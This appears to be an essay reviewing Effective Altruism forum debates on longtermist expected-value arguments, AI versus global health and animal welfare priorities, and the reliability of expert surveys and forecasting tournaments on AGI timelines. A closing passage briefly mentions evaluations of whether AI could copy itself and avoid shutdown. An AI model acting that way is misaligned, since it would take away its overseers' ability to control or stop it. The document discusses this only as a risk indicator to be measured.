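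Ryan Greenblatt addressed both of Mathers's points. On the first, he pointed to an earlier reply by the researcher Carl Shulman and to discussions of the time of perils. On the second, population size, he argued that very large populations aren't vanishingly unlikely, because some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and no group clearly opposes it. In any case, he expected natural selection to eventually raise fertility again.

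This kind of reply averages over the possibilities, so if the time of perils hypothesis has even a modest chance of being true, the expected value stays large, as in the calculation above. Thorstad is familiar with the reply. In a podcast interview that Leah Pierson quoted in the thread, he said that longtermists start with an advantage of 10 or 15 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and give some up in response to each objection. They might concede eight over population and nine over the time of perils. Either concession alone would leave them with some advantage, but the two together total 17 orders of magnitude, which is more than they started with.

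Whether those orders of magnitude run out depends on how much each objection reduces the expected value. Mathers's 25% reduces it by less than one order of magnitude, which is why he and Thorstad reach such different conclusions. Leonard Dung mentioned a paper by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who found that the case for longtermism may depend on claims about the world that are plausible but not obvious, or on accepting tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* takes the second approach, arguing that any chance of infinite value outweighs everything else. This reasoning can justify nearly anything, and it is quite different from Mathers's point about a 24% share of experts.

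Vasco Grilo, a former colleague of Mathers, made the more practical objection that he knew of no modelling that showed how reducing near-term extinction risk makes long-term safety more likely. Preventing extinction in 2025 might just postpone it to 2026. If so, the project's benefit is even smaller than in the first row of the table.

Mathers thinks Thorstad pushes points in his own favour "a bit far" and probably hasn't looked as hard for mistakes that make the future seem smaller than it is. But he is sympathetic to Thorstad's view that if people keep finding ways the estimates could be wildly wrong, they should at some point stop trusting them. He also found it "disturbing" how far leading organisations seemed to have ignored Thorstad's work while basing decisions on the assumptions it criticises. Trammell said the people best placed to reply had at first seen nothing new in it, and had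 later moved on to questions about AI because AI was progressing so quickly. That explains the lack of replies, but 80,000 Hours was making its largest bet on AI in the same period.

### Comparing AI with global health and animal welfare

Thorstad's objection would matter much less if AI safety were worth funding for the sake of people alive today. Mathers mentioned this in his question, but only as a possibility. Others had debated it in March 2025 under Bowerman's *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the forum version of the organisation's announcement. Michael Dickens wrote that one can care about existential risk without longtermism, but probably can't make it the top priority, because work on factory farming looks much more cost-effective in the near term, and GiveWell's top charities probably do too. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours thought the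 risks from AGI were high enough to prioritise without relying on tiny probabilities, though one might have to care somewhat about future beings.

Their disagreement depends on how much safety spending reduces the danger from AI, which nobody has measured. Suppose there is a 10% chance of AGI soon and a 10% chance that it would then kill everyone, and that $1 billion of safety work removes 1% of that danger. The money then saves 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive, in expectation, at $1,250 each. If it removes a hundredth as much of the danger, the cost is $125,000 each, which is far too high to compete with the best health charities. The first figure would be competitive, even though both assume the same chance of AGI.

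In that thread Mathers said he was impressed that 80,000 Hours was doing something socially awkward because it thought it was right. He objected to its use of a Metaculus forecast but did not compare AI risk with global health or animal welfare.

Even if AGI is close, other causes are not pointless, as some people conclude on the grounds that advanced AI will either solve the problems or kill everyone. If there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, that risk alone leaves 90% of the expected value of work whose benefits come later, and nearly all the value of work whose benefits come sooner. A malaria net given out now protects a child decades before Mathers's median date for AGI. Rocky argued that if transformative AI is five years away, specialists in nuclear and biological risks need to do their best work immediately. 80,000 Hours mostly agreed.

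The idea that AI will solve everything is harder to defend for farmed animals. The commenter Maxtandy suggested that people may always prefer meat from an animal, even when cultured meat is identical. If people keep control of a superintelligent AI and still want meat, hundreds of trillions of animals could suffer. On this view, preventing human extinction isn't clearly good unless people's treatment of animals also changes.

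Mathers's remarks on health and animals are scattered and mostly undated, and they come from arguments about other things. In one comment he gave a reason to be suspicious of counting lost potential lives. Rich countries have lower fertility than poor ones, so anything that helps a poor country develop probably prevents some births. If those missing lives always count as a loss, development starts to look bad, and he found it strange to wait for fertility figures before deciding whether it is good. He wasn't discussing AI, but longtermists count potential lives in the same way when they say that extinction would be astronomically bad. They can answer that development may also make the long-term future larger or safer, but then the value of malaria nets depends on a very uncertain forecast.

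Mathers thought it seemed silly to say that helping insects could do more good than helping more usual beneficiaries, but he admitted that there are reasonably strong arguments that this is true, or at least might be. He didn't think giving up utilitarianism would solve the problem, because it arises for any theory that ranks outcomes as better or worse, and he thought any sane theory takes consequences into account. A theory could make an exception for insects, but he considered that cheating unless someone could justify the exception.

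Estimates of animal welfare can be large enough to outweigh every other cause. In reply to Mathers's question about Thorstad, Grilo estimated that the welfare of marine arthropods, such as crustaceans, matters about 2.5 million times as much as that of all humans. Such estimates usually multiply the number of animals by the chance that they are sentient and the amount of welfare each would have if they were.

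In an undated exchange, apparently with Grilo, Mathers argued against one reason for counting every creature, the principle that if two systems differ only infinitesimally, one can't have exactly zero moral value while the other has more than zero. He compared it to the paradox of the heap. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to make a heap, but together these claims imply that a million grains aren't a heap. Mathers applied the same reasoning to a horse called Bob. Bob has no moral value once he is dead, and if he has none at one moment, it seems he had none an instant earlier. Repeating that step back through Bob's life implies that he never had any moral value. Mathers concluded that because this is absurd, something must be wrong with the principle.

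Mathers is right that a category with a blurry boundary doesn't partly include everything. As he said, a man of five foot one isn't even slightly tall. But this doesn't show that insects have no moral value, and he agreed elsewhere that one would need an argument to assume that. As long as there is some chance that insects are sentient, multiplying it by their enormous numbers still gives a large expected value. Mathers accepts the same reasoning when he says that a low probability of AGI is worth worrying about.

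## Whose judgement to trust: experts, forecasters and community consensus

Mathers and Bouchard argued partly about how much weight she should give to other people's disagreement. On 13 November 2025 he told her that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had put the rapid scenario at 23%, more than 2,000 times her figure of below 1 in 10,000. He thought hearing this should change her estimate even before she saw the survey, unless she was very confident that he was lying or mistaken, or that the Institute had chosen its experts incompetently. But he added that the epistemology of disagreement is very complicated, and that holding out against an expert consensus may sometimes be fine.

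He found her position so hard to defend because a tiny probability is difficult to keep if one admits any real chance that other people know better. If Bouchard gives a 1% chance that the panel's figure is right and a 99% chance that hers is, the weighted average is about 0.24%, or 24 times her original number.

Mathers recommends *deference*, the practice of adjusting one's belief because of what others believe, yet his own 2–3% is only about a tenth of the panel's figure. The two are consistent for someone who gives the panel a weight of 10% and otherwise thinks the scenario has almost no chance, since that person ends up at 2.3%. But Mathers doesn't explain why the panel should get a tenth of the weight and not half, which would give more than 11%. The result also depends on the method of averaging. Some forecasters prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, and on that method a 1%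 weight on the panel raises Bouchard's number by only about 8%. So his argument gives Bouchard reason to doubt her extreme confidence, but it doesn't establish what number she should adopt.

### Bouchard's reply and the error in the survey

Bouchard refused to change her view based on a survey she hadn't read, particularly one that measured only other people's opinions. She worried about *information cascades*, in which people adopt one another's estimates and then treat the resulting agreement as new evidence. She recalled reading an account by someone from the Bay Area rationalist community, who described people sitting in a circle and telling each other earlier and earlier dates for AGI.

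Correlated errors are a serious problem for any survey. If the errors of 100 forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average forecast is only about as informative as that of two independent forecasters.

Bouchard then found the report, which showed that 28% of the respondents had ties to effective altruism, though the Institute had reweighted the answers so that this group counted for 12%. Only around 45% of the experts had technical expertise in AI. The EA ties alone can't explain the gap. If 23% is an average, the other respondents would still have averaged 12.5% even if everyone with EA ties had answered 100%. The other respondents may have picked up the same ideas without joining the movement.

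Bouchard (2025) made a better objection, to the question itself, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. The Institute had asked people to predict what percentage of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as "best matching" the state of AI at the end of 2030, with no option for "none of these". Even the slow scenario has AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots loading dishwashers in some homes. Forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032.

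A week later she noticed a worse problem, that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The forum writer titotal gives an example in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Someone might think rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, they think there is a 90% chance the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, a 20% chance the panel will wrongly say it did. They should then give a 36% chance that the panel will pick "rapid" (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2), well above the 23% chance they give to rapid progress itself.

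Because the Institute had asked for a share of the panel, the best answer also depends on how it scores forecasts. If the 90% and 20% are shares of the vote, the best answer is 36% under squared error but 20% under absolute error. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and titotal suspected that many had simply given their probability of rapid progress.

Under the same assumptions about the panel, an answer of 23% would mean that it believed rapid progress had only about a 4% chance, which is close to Mathers's own number. Those assumptions are invented, so this doesn't show that the panel agreed with him, but nobody can tell from the answers whether it did.

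Mathers had misread the question as well, both when he answered it and when he quoted the result to Bouchard. He apologised and largely withdrew his claim that she should revise her view because of it, though he still thought the survey was suggestive evidence that she was far from expert opinion. On 18 November he asked forum users not to downvote her post, since she had "changed my mind quite a lot". He had told her to trust his report of the survey unless she was confident he was mistaken, but he was mistaken, so she was right to insist on reading the survey first.

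Part of his argument still holds. Anyone who expects nearly a quarter of a sensible panel to choose "rapid" must expect a lot of progress by 2030, and Mathers thought that was hard to reconcile with a tiny chance of AGI two years later.

Connacher Murphy, an author of the report, replied to Bouchard on 17 November and agreed that the results needed the words "best matching". He defended the rest of the design. People may never agree on which scenario came true, but researchers can count the panel's votes in 2030 and reward whoever predicted them well. By 2 December the Institute had corrected both the report and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), its announcement on the EA Forum. The new wording is that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. (Mathers had called the figure a median. If it is a mean, a few very high answers could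 have pulled it up.)

Ezra Karger, also of the Institute, told titotal that several other pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. This seems fair. The error affected one question out of 18, as titotal accepted, but it was the question closest to what most readers wanted to know.

### Other surveys and their wording

The rest of the panel's work doesn't depend on that question. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

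The panelists have since raised their estimates of how much AI will matter. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the groups.

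A later wave, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), is more relevant to the danger. The median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, killing more than 10% of people within five years, at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Most people would want to reduce even a 2% chance of such a catastrophe.

Small changes in a question's wording can shift experts' forecasts by decades. Bouchard cited a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for AI that can do all *tasks* and 2116 for AI that can do all *occupations*, although the two descriptions sound nearly equivalent.

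Bouchard preferred a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Bouchard reported that 76% of its respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Mjreard, who was defending EA's spending on AI, argued that someone who picks "unlikely" when "very unlikely" is available probably means a chance above 10%. Mathers agreed with Mjreard about the spending but didn't accept this argument, because people attach very different percentages to such words. He took the answers only as evidence that the experts didn't think the idea "totally stupid". Jason similarly argued that the figure was consistent with most experts putting the chance above 10% but didn't establish that they do.

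The AAAI question also gave no date and covered only current approaches, so a researcher could expect AGI in 2035 from some new technique and still answer "very unlikely". The survey is therefore good evidence against the idea that nearly all experts expect scaling to be enough, which Bouchard thinks too many EAs take for granted, but poor evidence for odds of 1 in 1,000. Mathers also argued that if Bouchard thinks no survey of experts is any good, she can't confidently say that EAs are out of step with the experts. She replied that she had criticised EAs mainly for not knowing that many experts doubt scaling, and that she was now less sure what even the AAAI result meant.

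### What happened when the two sides argued

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Unlike a survey, it was designed to make people defend their opinions as well as state them. Participants worked alone and then in teams, and the Institute paid them for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy. Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 today, it also rewarded them for predicting what other participants would say.

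The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk, and few people changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* adds that the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of every risk.

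The superforecasters' records are a limited reason to side with them, because they came mostly from questions that resolve within two years, and largely from geopolitics. About 42% of the experts had attended an EA meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, so the expert median partly reflects opinion inside the movement. Framing may have affected both groups. When the Institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as a percentage, the median was 5%, but when it asked for odds and gave examples such as lightning strikes, the median was 1 in 15 million. An Institute employee expected the effect to be smaller among the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested that.

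Despite the superforecasters' low estimates, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, and again when asked to divide 100 additional researchers. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when they had to divide $50 billion from scratch, at the end of the tournament. Their combination of low estimates and support for spending on AI risk is much like Mathers's, and they had little connection to EA. However, the Institute asked them to choose only among existential risks, so their answers don't show how they would rank AI against malaria nets or farmed animals.

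The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate on the 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes how both groups had been too conservative on AI. Language models beat expectations on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the superforecasters had underestimated them more than the experts had. That is a reason to give superforecasters less extra trust on AI than their title suggests, and it applies to Mathers's 2–3% estimate as well.

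The Institute tried again in April and May 2023, with people it had chosen because they disagreed. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week project with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate had little to do with even these shifts. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because policymakers and the public had started paying attention after GPT-4.

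The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of their disagreement. Nor do their long-run forecasts of powerful AI, defined as AI that exceeds people's cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics gave it a 90% chance by 2100 and the worried group 88%. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the idea that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives.

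In the discussion of the study, one superforecaster argued that if careful people spend many hours on a long, informal argument and still find it weak, others should trust it less. Another commenter objected that the organisers had picked these people for their scepticism. The objection is right, and it applies equally to the worried participants, whom Open Philanthropy staff and others in EA had recommended. But the tournament had produced the same stalemate with a much broader group of superforecasters. Some arguments for a high risk clearly don't persuade intelligent outsiders, though that alone doesn't show whether the fault lies with the outsiders or with the people making the arguments.

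### Where the community's belief came from

Mathers told Bouchard that many people with short timelines have probably worked out how they would answer her, but he suspected that many others in EA were "just following what they see as EA consensus". He gave no numbers, and this is an impression from someone who reads the forum a lot. There is nothing wrong with deferring when one lacks the time or knowledge to judge, and he had just asked Bouchard to do some of it herself. The mistake is to count opinions formed by deferring as separate evidence.

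Bouchard blames LessWrong and its best-known writer, Yudkowsky. She thinks they have taught EAs to distrust academia and mainstream science. Mathers wrote on 8 December 2025, in the thread under the post on the AI bubble, that he thought EA's focus on AI came largely instead from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who knew MacAskill and Ord when they were founding the movement and whose Future of Humanity Institute was just down the corridor. Mathers, who was in Oxford at the time, remembered people there discussing AI as a serious contender for the best cause by 2014, and perhaps a little earlier.

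He was careful about how much this proves. He couldn't remember who the people were, and he found it hard to know who had influenced whom because Bostrom and Yudkowsky were always talking to each other. Denkenberger replied that he had become interested in existential risk by a different route, largely through a 1999 book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

Mathers distinguished people who believe AGI is imminent from people making long-shot bets. He thought history supported this distinction, because the Oxford group had been much more cautious about dates. As late as 2022, MacAskill wrote that AGI might be more than fifty years away, though it could come within twenty. Oxford's peer-reviewed work on long-shot bets only partly answers Bouchard's charge that the whole enterprise lacks scholarly standards, because the referees judged whether the bets are rational, not whether AGI has an 8% chance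 of arriving by 2036.

Linch thought that Mathers was answering the wrong question. He wrote that EAs believe AGI is reasonably likely mainly because the best available evidence supports it. He compared explaining the belief by who knew whom to explaining Google's use of advertising by the companies it happened to buy. Mathers conceded that his kind of explanation presupposes that EAs are wrong, "or at least, merely luckily right". He had only meant that if the belief needs a sociological explanation, LessWrong explains less of it than Bouchard thinks. Bouchard saw no conflict between the two kinds of explanation, since someone can believe in evolution both because it is true and because she learned it at school.

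Linch then argued that even if EAs had never met Bostrom or read LessWrong, people like them would by 2025 have reached much the same view of AGI's probability and risk, give or take an order of magnitude. Superforecasters are a rough stand-in for such people, so their views offer a partial check. They ranked AI first for extra money and put the probability of extinction from AI about eight times lower than the experts did, which is just within Linch's margin. But an order of magnitude is a large difference when people are dividing a budget. Linch also thought the details could have differed, with perhaps more EAs in favour of speeding AI up, or more who were uneasy about the movement's closeness to AI companies.

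### What a track record can show

Past accuracy might settle whom to trust if arguments don't. In April 2026 the writer Dylan Matthews argued that the people worried about AI have often been right. The tournament gives him some support, since the more sceptical group underestimated AI progress by a wider margin. The panel's upward revision in 2026 also gives him some support.

People worried about AI have also made forecasts that missed. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by September. He later said this was true of many teams at Anthropic and some other companies, but not everywhere. Metaculus's forecast date for AGI slipped from 2030 to 2033 during 2025. Bouchard, for her part, says that around 2016 she was telling EAs that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, was wrong to neglect machine learning,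 the approach behind nearly all the progress since. Collecting only one side's successes can make that side look prescient, so the fairest evidence comes from forecasts that people wrote down in advance and scored whether or not they came true.

Forecasters who score well on such questions may not be good at judging the risk of catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators but disagreed widely about extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues searched for questions resolving by 2030 that would narrow the disagreement between their two groups. One of the best was whether evaluators such as METR would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, like copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.
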